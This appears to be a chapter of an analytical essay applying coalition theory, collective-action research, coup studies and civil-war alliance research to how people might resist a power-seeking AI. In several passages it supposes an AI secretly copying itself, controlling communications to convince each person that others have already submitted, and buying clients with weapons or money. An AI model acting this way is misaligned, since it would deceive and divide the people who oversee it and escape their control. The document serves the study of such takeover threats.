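An AI that sought power would face billions of people at once, rather than one actor at a time as in the payoff model. Whether people balance against it may depend a good deal on how many have to act together and how well they can see what others are doing.

### Three players and a prize

The smallest group in which someone can take sides has three members. In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow published a theory of the coalitions that form in such a group. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) sets out its assumptions. The theory assumes that a stronger member can control a weaker one and will try to, and that everyone wants to control as many of the others as possible. It also assumes that two people's strengths add up when they combine, and that if someone tries to force a weaker person into a bad alliance, that person will form a better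 one against him.

Suppose A has a strength of 3, while B and C have 2 each. If B joins A, the pair can beat C, but B will be the junior partner. If B joins C, the two are equals and together are stronger than A. C is in the same position, so Caplow predicted that B and C would ally. He expected no coalition if A was stronger than B and C combined, since they could not beat A even together and A would need neither of them.

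The psychologists Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested the theory in 1957 with a board game. *Age- and Sex-Differences in the Formation of Coalitions* (Vinacke and Gullickson, 1963) describes the game in detail. Three players draw counters with different weights and race along a path. The experimenter throws one die for all of them, and each player moves that number multiplied by their counter's weight, so the heaviest counter wins unless the others combine. Any two players may ally and move as one piece with their weights added. They first have to agree how to divide a prize of 100 points, and they cannot leave the alliance until the game ends. Adult players soon realised that the bargaining settled the result, and mostly stopped moving the counters.

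Shelly's 1968 thesis, *A Test of a Stochastic Model of Coalition Formation Under Two Conditions*, reprints the counts. Players faced each distribution of strength in about 90 games.

| Strengths | Two weaker players allied | Strongest allied with one of them | No alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2 | 64 | 25 | 1 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 59 | 29 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 7 | 18 | 62 |
| 4, 2, 1 | 8 | 22 | 60 |

If players had paired up at random, the two weaker ones would have allied in a third of the games. They allied in about two-thirds of the games where together they could win, and hardly ever where they could not. In the games they could not win, some players allied with the strongest, who gained nothing from having a partner. Shelly attributes this to the same people having played all the distributions and learned to think of any alliance as worth having.

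This looks like balancing, but the players may only have wanted a partner who would take a smaller share of the prize. Stronger partners tended to get larger shares. If partners with strengths of 4, 3 and 2 divide the prize in proportion to strength, the middle player gets 60% by allying with the weakest and 43% by allying with the strongest. The weakest gets 40% with the middle player and 33% with the strongest. These two therefore do best by allying with each other, even if neither is afraid of anyone. The sociologist William Gamson used this reasoning in his theory that people form the minimum winning coalition, the alliance with the least combined strength that can still win, because it gives each member the largest share.

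Shelly's own experiment separates the two motives to some extent. His players could communicate only through switches and lights. In twenty groups he fixed the division of the prize in proportion to strength, and in another twenty he fixed it at half each, so that every partner took the same share. With strengths of 4, 3 and 2, the two weaker players allied in 15 games under the first rule and 11 under the second, a difference too small to be reliable. So the share a partner takes probably doesn't fully explain the choice, and people can form alliances without meeting face to face.

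Harold Kelley and A. J. Arrowood, two psychologists, objected that all three players in these games had the same power, whatever their counters weighed, because any two could beat the third. They found that players who were told more about the game paid less attention to the weights. In a later experiment, Vinacke and three colleagues found no such general change, although the players who best understood the explanation tended to treat all partners alike. Kline notes that later studies of unequal players also had conflicting results. In some, the two weaker players unite, while in others all three pairs form equally often. He suspects that flaws in the experiments could have produced both results.

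Players can also prefer the strongest partner. In a 1966 experiment by Jerome Chertkoff, three people bargained as if at a political convention, and he varied the chance that the winning candidate would succeed afterwards. Improving the strongest player's prospects could make that player the most desirable ally, a small case of bandwagoning for profit. Preston found that players scored more when they joined the weaker of their two opponents, yet most began by choosing the stronger. Cooperative players gradually switched to the weaker, but competitive ones kept choosing the stronger.

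Some groups did not want a contest. Vinacke and Gullickson report that when all three players were equally strong, half of the groups of college women agreed at least once to share the prize three ways, compared with only 7% of the groups of college men.

In groups of three, then, people often balance against someone who looks strong, if they can win. But in the laboratory the strongest player could not punish anyone, and the prize was a score. The experimenter also enforced every agreement, acting as the common power that Hobbes thought people needed before they could trust one another.

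### A band against a bully

Foragers must enforce their own agreements, and they have much more at stake than the points in an experiment. In *Hierarchy in the Forest*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1999) argues that nomadic hunter-gatherers live as equals because the rank and file unite against anybody who tries to dominate them. He sees their equality as an odd kind of hierarchy, with the weak jointly on top, and thinks humans generally lived this way until about 12,000 years ago. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* (Ronay, 2025) lists the methods anthropologists have recorded: criticism, ridicule, disobedience, desertion, removal and even assassination. A band can begin with the mild ones, which carry little risk, and see who joins in before it tries anything dangerous.

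A band usually has a few dozen members who have known each other for years. They can talk about a bully before they confront him, and everyone notices who stays out of it. The bully also has to sleep within reach of the people he has offended. An AI would not have that weakness. The band's other advantages come from its small size, and they would help against any opponent its members recognised as a threat.

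Boehm admits that the ethnographic evidence is thin and that anyone writing about the Paleolithic has to reason indirectly. The equality he describes also applied more to men than to women. Ronay thinks such equality depends on how people get their food. The Hadza of Tanzania share what they catch and carry few possessions, so a dominant man would have little to seize. Among the Yanomamö of Brazil and Venezuela, game gathers at particular bends in the rivers, and a man who can take and hold such a place gains something. Chiefdoms with hereditary leaders became increasingly common from about 5,000 years ago. By then many people stored food and lived in larger, settled communities, and it's hard to tell which of these changes did most to weaken the coalition of the weak.

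People sometimes want a dominant leader, too. Ronay cites research in which conflict between groups, economic uncertainty and reminders of terrorism made people favour one. A group that is afraid of its neighbours may put up with a bully it would otherwise drive out. The same fear could lead people to support a powerful AI if they saw it as protection against a rival country.

### Why larger groups do less for themselves

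Larger groups have more strength to resist with but often use less of it, because they face a collective-action problem. Everyone gains if the group acts, but each member gains more by letting the others do it, as the economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

Suppose a contribution costs one person $10 and makes every member of the group, including him, $1 better off. In a group of five, the total benefit is $5, less than the contribution costs. In a group of a thousand, the total benefit is $1,000, but the contributor still gets only $1 of it. If everyone is self-interested, nobody contributes, and the larger the group, the more its members lose. Olson argued that large groups need separate rewards or penalties for individuals. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) point out in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* that this is why states make people pay taxes and unions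 press for compulsory membership.

A small group can escape the problem if one member cares enough to pay alone. Olson and Zeckhauser imagine two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose that without an ally, Big Atlantis would buy 10 units of defence and Little Atlantis would buy 4. Once they are allies, Big Atlantis's 10 units protect them both, so Little Atlantis has more defence than it would have paid for and buys none. If the protection leaves Little Atlantis feeling richer, it may buy some defence after all, but less than its share.

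The two allies together also buy too little. Another unit might cost 10 and be worth 7 to one ally and 5 to the other. Neither will buy it alone, although it is worth 12 to them together.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the argument on the fourteen NATO members that had armed forces in 1964. The United States spent 9% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%. Their rankings of the countries by size and by share spent had a correlation of 0.49 (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match), which is moderate support from a small sample. Portugal, the second-smallest economy, spent the second-largest share, 7.7%, while fighting an independence movement in Angola. Olson and Zeckhauser use this to show that an ally may arm for its own purposes and strengthen the alliance incidentally. People facing an AI will probably likewise be more willing to secure their own computers and savings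 than to pay for something that protects everyone equally.

Olson and Zeckhauser suggest that free riding among states, known as buck-passing, should fade in an all-out war, because a country may want defence so badly that it will not cut back when its allies do more. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American forces grew beside it. An obvious emergency might likewise reduce free riding among those facing an AI. But the British government taxed and conscripted its citizens, so the example is much better evidence of what a state will do in an emergency than of what a crowd will do when each member is free to leave.

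They also suggest that small countries are drawn to neutrality because even a large sacrifice by them hardly affects the balance of power, but they say only that the pattern is consistent with their model. If this explanation is right, the pull toward neutrality should be much stronger for one person among billions.

### When one person is enough

Some tasks need only one person. Anybody who notices that an AI system is secretly copying itself can raise the alarm, and a second report adds little. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma.

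Each of *n* people gets a benefit *b* if at least one of them acts. Anyone who acts pays a cost *c*, which is smaller than *b*, so each would act if he knew that nobody else would. They decide at the same moment and cannot consult. Let *q* be the probability that a given person abstains. Someone who acts is sure of *b* − *c*. Someone who abstains gets *b* unless all the other *n* − 1 people abstain too, so he can expect *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹). If the people are alike and each is willing to leave the decision to chance, the two results must be equal, which gives

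*q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)).

The probability that nobody acts is *q* multiplied by itself *n* times, or

(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

If acting costs a fifth of what it protects, so that *c*/*b* is 0.2, the results are these:

| People who could act | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.16% | 20% |

The average number of people who act stays at about 1.6 however large the group becomes, because each person's chance of acting falls by almost exactly enough to offset the larger numbers. Adding witnesses therefore makes the group slightly less safe, and most of the added risk comes while the group is still small. Going from two people to ten raises the chance of failure by 13 percentage points, and going from ten to a thousand raises it by only about 3 more.

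In a large group, the chance that nobody acts is close to *c*/*b*. If whoever raises the alarm loses only a hundredth as much as the alarm protects, a group of a thousand will fail to raise it about 1% of the time. If they lose nine-tenths as much, perhaps because reporting the problem will end their career, the group will fail about 90% of the time. Reducing what people lose by reporting a dangerous AI would do far more than increasing the number of people who could report it.

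The formula probably overstates the risk that nobody in a large group will volunteer. When the economists Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith ran the game in a laboratory study published in 2017, individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as Diekmann's analysis predicts. But contrary to his prediction, the larger groups ended up without a volunteer less often than the small ones. Some people volunteer out of conscience or by mistake, and a large group is more likely to contain one of them. A group can also avoid the dilemma by making one person responsible, as a ship does when it posts a lookout.

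### When many people have to act

A strike, a mass refusal to obey orders and the shutdown of data centres in many places at once all need many participants. Suppose that a strike by 1,000 workers succeeds if at least 400 take part, and that each worker values success at 100 and loses 20 by taking part. One worker's choice decides the result only if exactly 399 of the others strike. If each of the others strikes independently with the same probability, the chance of that is below 3%, whatever that probability is. His effect on the outcome is then worth less than 3 to him, which is less than the 20 he would lose, so he stays at work.

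Strikes happen anyway, partly because people care about more than the outcome. They may be ashamed to let their colleagues down, or angry enough to take part whatever the consequences. The risk to each person also falls as more people take part. Police who can arrest 50 people will take half of a crowd of 100, but only one in 200 of a crowd of 10,000. Expecting others to act can therefore be a reason to join a mass protest, whereas in the volunteer's dilemma it is a reason to stay at home. Someone who would never have gone first may join once enough others have.

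The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a small change in one person's willingness to join can determine whether a crowd riots. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person will join them. In his example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, then the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first person.

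The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would describe one as a mob and the other as respectable citizens watching a lone vandal. Granovetter designed this example so that a small change would alter the outcome, but he found similar jumps in a more realistic crowd, whose thresholds followed a bell curve around an average of 25. When the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ, was a little below 12.2, only about six people rioted, but when it was a little above, nearly everyone did. An analyst who surveyed a population and found most people willing to resist an AI if others did would still not know whether to expect resistance from a handful of people or nearly everyone.

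The economist Timur Kuran added that people often hide what they want. Under a government that punishes dissent, someone who hates it may applaud it in public, and his neighbours take him for a supporter. They then overestimate the danger of speaking out. Kuran used this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone, including many participants. In a survey he cites, taken a few months after the East German government fell, 76% of East Germans said that the revolution had taken them completely by surprise. The marches in Leipzig had grown from about 70,000 people on 9 October to roughly 300,000 two weeks later.

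Kuran's account has a weakness much like the one in Walt's idea of threat. Nobody can observe hidden preferences beforehand, so the theory can explain any sudden revolution afterwards without having predicted it. Kuran accepts this and argues that such events are unpredictable. We can still say in advance that public obedience to an AI would be poor evidence that people support it, and public hostility poor evidence that they would resist it.

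### Expecting the winner

In a coup, soldiers have to choose a side within hours, often without knowing what their colleagues will do. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied these choices in *Seizing Power* (2014), using interviews with participants in Ghana's coups and data on coup attempts around the world. He argues that most officers want above all to avoid a war inside the army and to avoid being on the losing side, so they join the side they expect other officers to join. Some other scholars treat a coup as a battle, which the stronger force wins, or as something like an election, in which officers support the side they prefer.

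Expectations can outweigh preferences, as an example with invented numbers shows. An officer loses 60 if he is on the losing side, and gets 10 in satisfaction from standing by the government, which he prefers. Let *p* be his estimate of the chance that the coup succeeds. Joining it gives him −60(1 − *p*), and staying loyal gives him 10 − 60*p*, so he joins once *p* is above 0.58. If his loyalty is worth 30 to him, he joins once *p* is above 0.75. He stays loyal whatever he expects only if his loyalty is worth 60 or more. But *p* depends on the other officers, who are making the same calculation about him. If they all expect the coup to succeed, it succeeds, even though they may all have preferred the government.

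Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won, which is why they seize the radio station. An officer who hears a broadcast that the army has taken power also knows that every other officer has just heard it. Singh found that senior commanders have an advantage because they can shape expectations in meetings before anyone acts, while junior officers have to seize a transmitter first.

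The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 shows how force can fail when people don't expect it to succeed. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB. But they left Boris Yeltsin free, and the state television news showed him defying them from on top of a tank. Many officers then hesitated or refused to act, and the coup collapsed in three days.

The officers Singh describes are few, trained and armed, and they will have to work with the winners afterwards. Most civilians can stay at home during a coup, and people under an occupying army, discussed later, often have reasons to avoid both sides. The comparison with an AI works best for people whose cooperation the AI would need at a particular moment, such as the staff of a data centre or a military command. It might not have to frighten or persuade each of them if it could convince them all that the others had already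 given in. If it controlled the messages between them, it could do this more effectively than coup plotters with a radio station, because it could tell each person something different.

Expectations lead to mass resistance when people already want to resist, can see others doing so, and believe that a crowd will be safer than a few individuals. A known time and place helps. The Leipzig marches followed the Monday prayers at a city-centre church, so people thinking of joining knew where to find the others without an organiser or a leaflet. Someone also has to go first, and survive or at least be noticed. People with very low thresholds therefore matter far out of proportion to their number, as do institutions that can refuse publicly on behalf of many members.

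People who would rather resist may still submit en masse if they see only obedience around them, cannot talk safely, and think that early resisters will be punished alone. Under these conditions, a false report of the AI's victory may produce as much submission as a true one, at least for a while. Small groups offer some protection, because a dozen colleagues who trust one another can find out what each really thinks, which a million strangers cannot do. A large movement made up of such groups can keep some of the advantages of a foraging band, although each group still has to learn what the others think.

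When people submit only because they expect others to, their submission can also collapse quickly, as it did in East Germany. But the marchers in Leipzig could still succeed in October 1989, after forty years of obedience, because the government depended on soldiers, police and officials who could also change their minds. An AI that no longer needed people to carry out its orders would not have this weakness, so people who wanted to resist it would have to find out how many they were while it still needed people.

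## How armed factions and political movements choose sides

An armed faction that holds territory resembles a small state, but nobody recognises its borders, and its members can leave or join a rival. Fotini Christia's *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012) is the most direct attempt to apply alliance theory to such groups.

The behaviour she wanted to explain can look like pure opportunism. In May 1997 Abdul Malik Pahlawan, an Uzbek leader in northern Afghanistan, abandoned the alliance defending the region against the Taliban. He agreed to share power with them, and they marched into the city of Mazar-i-Sharif. Two days later, according to MIT News' *How civil wars evolve*, he realised his group would have less power than he had hoped. He joined two other ethnic groups and drove the Taliban out.

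### The smallest alliance that can win

Christia assumes that each faction wants to survive the war and then to hold as much power as it can in the state that follows. Each faction therefore looks for a minimum winning coalition, as Gamson expected players to do in laboratory games, because the winners will divide the government among themselves.

In a civil war, however, no experimenter makes allies divide power as they agreed. A strong faction may promise its ally a third of the ministries, then find it easier to disarm the ally or kill its leaders once their enemy has gone. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Nobody believes a promise that the faction making it will have no reason to keep later. A faction therefore has to compare its strength with that of its allies as well as its enemies.

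An example with invented numbers shows what follows from this. Three factions are at war, and the side with more strength wins.

| Stage of the war | A | B | C | C's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45 | 30 | 25 | Join B against A |
| After B's victories | 30 | 45 | 25 | Join A against B |
| B close to winning | 15 | 70 | 15 | Make terms with B |

At the start C joins B because, as Caplow argued, A would be the more dangerous partner and B and C together are still stronger than A. When B's victories make it the strongest faction, C faces the same danger from its own ally, so it changes sides, even though its own strength and beliefs have not changed. By switching, C gives up a victory that was within reach and prolongs the war, but Christia thinks a weak ally will often prefer this to winning and then being at its partner's mercy.

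In the last row, A and C together have less than half of B's strength, so C gains nothing by opposing B. Christia expects bandwagoning only when one side is about to win outright, as here, or when a foreign intervention has settled the outcome. Until then, she expects factions to keep changing sides. They should switch most often where they are roughly equal in strength, as in Lebanon, because a small gain or loss then changes which alliances can win. Where the government is much stronger than everyone else, as in Guatemala, a lost battle changes little.

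Walt expected weak states to bandwagon more readily than strong ones. Christia argues that weak factions have a reason to ally against the strongest faction for as long as some alliance can still stop it. She agrees with Walt that groups rush to join the winner late in a war, but it can be hard to date when a war reaches that stage. A commander with a Taliban column outside his village may have thought the war was over while it was still undecided elsewhere, so an analyst needs to know what the commander could see.

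Christia treats splits within factions as a second cause of new alliances. Battle losses usually fall more heavily on some parts of a group than on others. Local leaders whose men have suffered most begin to doubt that the group can protect them, and they may leave or try to take it over. These splits tend to follow regional divisions or leadership disputes that predate the war. A split changes the group's strength, which leads other factions to reconsider their alliances.

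### Fifty-three civil wars

Christia developed the theory from the wars in Afghanistan (1992–1998) and Bosnia (1992–1995). She did two years of field research in both countries and interviewed dozens of political leaders and warlords, including former members of the Taliban. She then tested the theory on earlier wars in Afghanistan (1978–1989) and Bosnia (1941–1945). She also collected data on individual Afghan commanders and Bosnian municipalities, to see whether people below the national leadership chose sides in the same way. Finally, she looked at 53 multiparty civil wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths each.

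Alliances changed at least once in 45 of the 53 wars, and at least three times in 27. On average, they changed about once every three years. In the average war, 46% of the original groups split or had an internal takeover, and only six wars had neither.

Christia argues that ethnicity, religion and language cannot explain why factions switch sides so often, because they hardly change during a war. She thinks leaders choose an ally for its power and then look for something they share with it but not with the enemy. They need this to justify the alliance to their followers, who care about identity even if the leaders' own choices do not depend on it.

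The figures are strong evidence against the idea that identity fixes who fights beside whom, but weaker evidence for Christia's claim that power explains the changes, since foreign money and personal feuds can change just as quickly. That claim depends on her case studies and local data. Identity could also rule out a few partners while leaving a leader free to choose among the rest. Alliances were more stable than the stories from Afghanistan suggest. When Christia gives longer wars more weight, the average falls to 0.25 alliance changes a year, so at least three-quarters of war years passed without one.

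### Objections to Christia's theory

In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 2* (McAllister, Mampilly and colleagues, 2013), three other political scientists review the book and Christia responds. One reviewer, Costantino Pischedda, thinks she underrates the risk of a longer war. An alliance only just strong enough to win will take longer to win than a larger one, and in the meantime a split or the loss of a foreign supplier could put it on the losing side. Christia replies that a faction has to weigh this risk against the risk that its own ally will destroy it after they win. Her reply shows that leaving an ally can be sensible, but whether it is depends on how far the faction trusts that ally, which is hard to observe.

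Pischedda also questions Christia's account of Bosnia, a central case in her book. In 1992 the Muslims and Croats fought together against the Serbs, the strongest party, as Christia's theory predicts. In 1993 the two groups began to fight each other, although the Serbs had become even stronger. Christia explains this by the balance of power within each region, where she finds that the parties did oppose whoever was strongest. Pischedda objects that she never establishes when the regional balance should matter more than the national one, and he attributes the Muslim-Croat reconciliation of 1994 to American pressure. Christia agrees that more research is needed on when each balance matters more, but replies that at either level the parties were responding to power, not identity.

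That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to use. An analyst who can choose between the national and the regional balance after the event will nearly always find one that fits, which is the vertical drift Singer complained about.

Rebels also fight each other when neither has any prospect of defeating the government soon. In 1956 France had 400,000 troops in Algeria, while the National Liberation Front had 15,000 to 20,000 regular fighters. The Front nevertheless spent those years fighting a rival independence movement, and wiped it out. The Tamil Tigers, fighting for a separate state in Sri Lanka, destroyed most of the other Tamil rebel groups in 1986, when the government was much stronger than any of them. Christia answers that her theory is about probabilities, so such exceptions do not refute it. The theory predicts fewer changes of alliance where the government is dominant, and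 her data support this. But that prediction does not address Pischedda's question, which was why weak groups attack each other at all.

He suggests that groups claiming to represent the same people can absorb each other's recruits and supporters, so destroying a rival may be the quickest way to become strong enough to fight the government. According to an ISSF review, Peter Krause treats each national movement as a small international system and classifies it by whether one group dominates, several groups have allied, or the movement is divided. By his classification, the Algerian movement came under a single dominant group before it won.

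Groups that lose fights with rivals on their own side may turn to the common enemy for protection. Staniland (2012), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, found that lethal competition among insurgents was an important reason some of them joined the state in Iraq, Kashmir and Sri Lanka. Like the Third World rulers in David's account of omnibalancing, these insurgents sought help against whoever was most likely to kill them. People who opposed an AI might similarly fight over who should lead the opposition, and the losers might then accept the AI's protection.

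The political scientist Zachariah Mampilly objects that Christia treats followers as if they go wherever their leaders take them. He was in eastern Sri Lanka in 2004 when the Tigers' commander there, known as Karuna, broke away and sided with the government. Eastern Tamils had reason to resent the Tigers' leadership, because they had supplied more troops and suffered more casualties than northerners but held fewer senior posts. But many of Karuna's fighters stayed with the Tigers or quit fighting, and the two factions killed each other in large numbers. In southern Sudan, many fighters also stayed with the main rebel army when their commanders left to join the government.

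Christia replies that leaders still have wide latitude, and that some desertion does not affect her account of when they change sides. She adds that she would expect uneven losses of this kind to cause a split. Both may be right, because they are explaining different people's choices. Mampilly's cases show that a leader who changes sides may bring far fewer people than he had commanded. But Karuna's defection still mattered a great deal, because it helped the army defeat the Tigers completely in 2009. An AI that won over the head of an organisation might likewise get only part of the organisation, but that part could be enough for its purposes.

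Paul Staniland asks why Christia's theory treats the group as the basic unit. Christia assumes that people trust each other within a group and distrust each other between groups, but a group is itself an alliance of smaller networks that somebody had to build. If leaders care only about power, it is unclear why loyalty inside the group should matter to them. Christia attributes the Taliban's success largely to Pakistani support, but Staniland points out that Pakistan had earlier supported another Afghan group, led by Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, without the same result. He thinks the Taliban succeeded partly because they stayed united through setbacks and could turn outside help into an effective force.

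Christia answers that every theory has to take something as given, and that the omission would distort her findings only if whatever formed the groups also influenced their later choice of allies. Ideology may do both. Staniland notes that Yugoslavia's communists never allied with the fascist Ustashe during the Second World War, and that the Afghan commander Ahmad Shah Massoud kept resisting the Taliban while others defected or fled. A group that forms around a belief may rule out certain allies from the start, however strong those allies are. Such refusals may be uncommon, but they matter in a contest that a few determined opponents could keep going.

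### Local quarrels and outside sponsors

Factions may also have smaller concerns than who wins the war. *Why Factions Switch Sides in Civil Wars* (Seymour, 2014), a study of Sudan, finds that they switch mainly for material gain and for military support in local struggles. These motives are strongest in weak states, where little prevents a group from changing sides. A commander who needs rifles to fight a neighbouring militia can get them from either side in the national war, and may switch when the other side offers more.

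Commanders have kept changing sides in Sudan's current war between the army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, which began in 2023. In October 2024 Abu Aqla Keikal, who led the paramilitaries in Gezira State, defected to the army, and in January 2025 the army recaptured Gezira's capital. TIMEP's *Sudan War* (2025) describes extreme violence against civilians by both sides while the warlords realign. According to ACLED's *How is RSF infighting reshaping the war in Sudan?*, two more senior commanders have since joined the army. Both belong to a clan that is part of the paramilitaries' core support, so a shared background did not keep them loyal.

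Seymour's factions combine bandwagoning for profit with omnibalancing. They would be a poor guide to how most people would respond to an AI, but an AI that offered money or weapons might gain some of them as clients. A militia leader could accept its help against a local enemy without asking who would end up controlling the country.

Otto (2018), in *The Grass Is Always Greener?*, tested when armed groups switch between fighting for a government and fighting against it, using records from 1989 to 2007. She expected more switching when the state was weak and when many other groups were on the same side, much as Christia expects factions to leave a crowded alliance. She also thought a group needs to be cohesive to change sides, because its members must agree to do it together. Groups that had already split from a larger one should find this easier, since their members tend to be more alike.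 She found that both the incentives to switch and the capacity to do so mattered. A cohesive group is therefore not necessarily loyal to its cause, since cohesion can also allow the whole group to change sides without breaking up, which Karuna failed to achieve.

An outsider who can punish cheating may persuade factions to trust each other. Popovic (2017), in *Inter-Rebel Alliances in the Shadow of Foreign Sponsors*, studied 165 pairs of rebel groups active in the same territory between 1975 and 2009. The pairs were allied in about a fifth of the years he counted, and were more likely to be allied if they shared a foreign sponsor. During the Soviet war in Afghanistan, Pakistan supplied arms to seven rebel parties and cut the share of any party that seemed to be holding back. Pakistani officers concluded that a party was not doing much fighting if its warehouse stayed full for months.

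Sponsors may prefer groups that were already willing to cooperate, in which case the figures exaggerate the sponsors' influence. Sponsors can also set their clients against each other, as Pakistan did in Kashmir. Still, the finding supports Christia's view that distrust keeps factions apart more than differences in identity do. Firms can enforce their alliances in court (see the next section), but it is much less clear whether anyone could hold an AI to its promises.

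### When a threat unites unarmed movements

A campaign group risks far less by joining a coalition than an armed faction does. Its partners may take the credit or attract its donors, but they are unlikely to kill its leaders after a victory. Campaign groups also have less reason to keep their coalitions small. When they stop a war or a law, everyone who wanted it stopped gets the full benefit, however many partners joined.

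The factions Christia describes want few allies because they expect to share control of a government with them after winning. People who only wanted to survive a misaligned AI would have nothing to divide, so they should want as many allies as they can find. But people who hoped to control whatever AI systems remained after its defeat would have the same reason as the factions to keep others out.

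Van Dyke and Amos, in *Social movement coalitions*, conclude from earlier research that political threats are among the strongest incentives for organisations to work together. They cite students at a largely Latino university who mobilised because they feared that they, their friends or their families would face harassment or deportation under Donald Trump's administration. The essays in *Strategic Alliances* (Van Dyke and McCammon, 2010) cover coalitions involving antiwar, environmental and labour movements, women's groups and ethnic organisations, in the United States and elsewhere.

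The kind of threat also seems to affect which groups unite. In a 2003 study of student protest at nine American colleges between 1930 and 1990, Nella Van Dyke found that local threats brought together groups within the same movement. Groups from different movements tended to unite when a larger threat affected several of them at once. This resembles Walt's balancing, but movements have no armies to combine, so they balance mainly by adding members and resources.

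Two problems limit what this research can show about responses to AI. Failures to unite are harder to study than coalitions, because threatened groups that never contact each other leave few records. The students also knew who was threatening them and with what, while people who worry about AI often disagree about both. Some fear for their jobs, some fear an AI takeover, and others think talk of a takeover distracts from harm that companies are already doing.

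### A model of why threatened groups stay divided

Park and Tegmark (2023) tried to explain this disunity with game theory in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*. They consider a future in which AI takes over most work and people lose first their economic bargaining power and then their political power. Artists, actors and writers are the current victims, and other workers, who will be affected later, do little to help them now. The opponents in the model are the companies that develop AI to replace people, along with those companies' supporters, so the model describes a conflict among humans rather than with an AI.

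The pro-human movement has *m* parts and the opposing movement has *n*. They fight a series of battles. The pro-human movement wins the war once it has won *n* more battles than it has lost, and it loses the war once it has lost *m* more than it has won. Suppose the opposing movement has *s* times as much strength in total. Each pro-human part then has a strength of 1/*m* and fights an opposing part with a strength of *s*/*n*. If each side's chance in a battle is proportional to its strength there, the pro-human movement wins a given battle with probability

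1/(1 + *sm*/*n*).

Writing *x* for *sm*/*n*, its chance of winning the war is

(1 − *x*ᵐ)/(1 − *x*ᵐ⁺ⁿ),

or *m*/(*m* + *n*) when *x* is exactly 1.

Splitting a movement makes each part weaker but lets the whole movement lose more battles before it is defeated. The table applies the formula to an opposing movement split in two.

| Parts in the pro-human movement | Chance of winning if opponents are half as strong | Chance of winning if opponents are twice as strong |
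|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 33% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 67% | 6% |

Splitting in two works slightly better than staying united against the weaker opponents, but any split makes defeat more likely against the stronger ones. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is always best if the opponents are strong enough, and they assume in the rest of the paper that AI companies and their supporters are that strong.

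The members next decide whether to unite. Each of them has to give something up now, while the benefits of victory come later and count for less the further away they are. A member agrees only if the total value of victory, multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning, is more than the value of what it gives up. With the stronger opponents in the table, uniting two parts raises the chance of winning from 20% to 33%, so victory has to be worth more than 7.5 times what the member gives up.

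Park and Tegmark derive five reasons why a member may refuse to unite with others. He may care little about the future, or underestimate how much defeat would harm him. He may think the opponents so weak that his side will win anyway, or so strong that nothing will help. If he believed the opponents were twenty times as strong, rather than twice, he would expect unity to add less than one percentage point to the chance of victory, and would agree only if victory were worth over 150 times what he would sacrifice. Campaigners who exaggerate the power of AI companies could therefore discourage the people they want to recruit. Fifth, he may want the other side to win, which Park and Tegmark call collaborationism.

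These results depend heavily on the assumption that unity requires unanimous consent. Because any member can prevent unity by refusing, every vote is decisive, which removes the collective-action problem that Olson described. Unanimity also makes unity harder to reach than it is for real coalitions, which can go ahead without a few members who refuse. The model is better at explaining why a few large organisations might fail to merge than why millions of people fail to join any of them.

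The historical evidence in the paper consists of selected examples. In one, a British force of 36,000 defeated about 150,000 Italian troops in North Africa by attacking them one position at a time. This shows how dangerous division can be, but the Italians were divided because their positions were too far apart to support each other, not because anyone refused to make the sacrifices needed to unite. The 2023 screenwriters' strike is closer to the subject. American writers stopped work for nearly five months and won significant protections against AI. Justine Bateman, a union member who advised on AI, had warned that the writers would no longer have the same leverage in three years. Park and Tegmark think AI companies also threatened the film studios, which might have sided with the writers against those companies. But the studios were in a contract dispute with the writers and, like the factions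 in Bosnia, fought their most immediate opponent.

### The charge of collaboration

Park and Tegmark's main example of a collaborationist is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by reward. In a 2023 talk in Shanghai, Sutton predicted that AI systems would displace humans fairly quickly and argued that people should prepare for this succession and not resist it. Park and Tegmark call his case egregious and object that he was offered a business partnership instead of being shunned. They make a milder charge of collaboration against specialists who earn large salaries by automating other people's work.

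Most people accused of collaborating with AI could reply that they see no common threat. The model defines a collaborationist as anyone who expects to be better off if the AI replacement movement wins. That includes people who betray their allies for money, but also people who never considered themselves allies. Sutton, for example, considers succession by AI desirable, and an engineer may believe that AI will cure diseases and that displaced illustrators will find other work. Neither is siding with something he regards as a danger, so neither is bandwagoning in Walt's sense or knowingly helping a threat.

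Park and Tegmark partly allow for this by noting that a collaborationist may be mistaken about his own interests. But whether he is mistaken depends on how dangerous AI is, which the model assumes and cannot show. Calling him a collaborator treats that question as settled. To change his mind, a critic needs evidence about the danger, whereas someone who knowingly betrayed his allies already has that evidence and would need a different incentive.

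One of Park and Tegmark's examples suggests that the distinction matters in practice. Benji Smith, a software developer, built a website called Prosecraft that produced statistics, such as word counts, from a collection of 25,000 books. He thought he was helping authors. Many were furious that he had used their work without permission, and he closed the site. Park and Tegmark regard this as a successful moral critique, and it was, but Smith had meant no harm to authors and cared what they thought of him. The critique might not have worked on someone who thought the authors were wrong.

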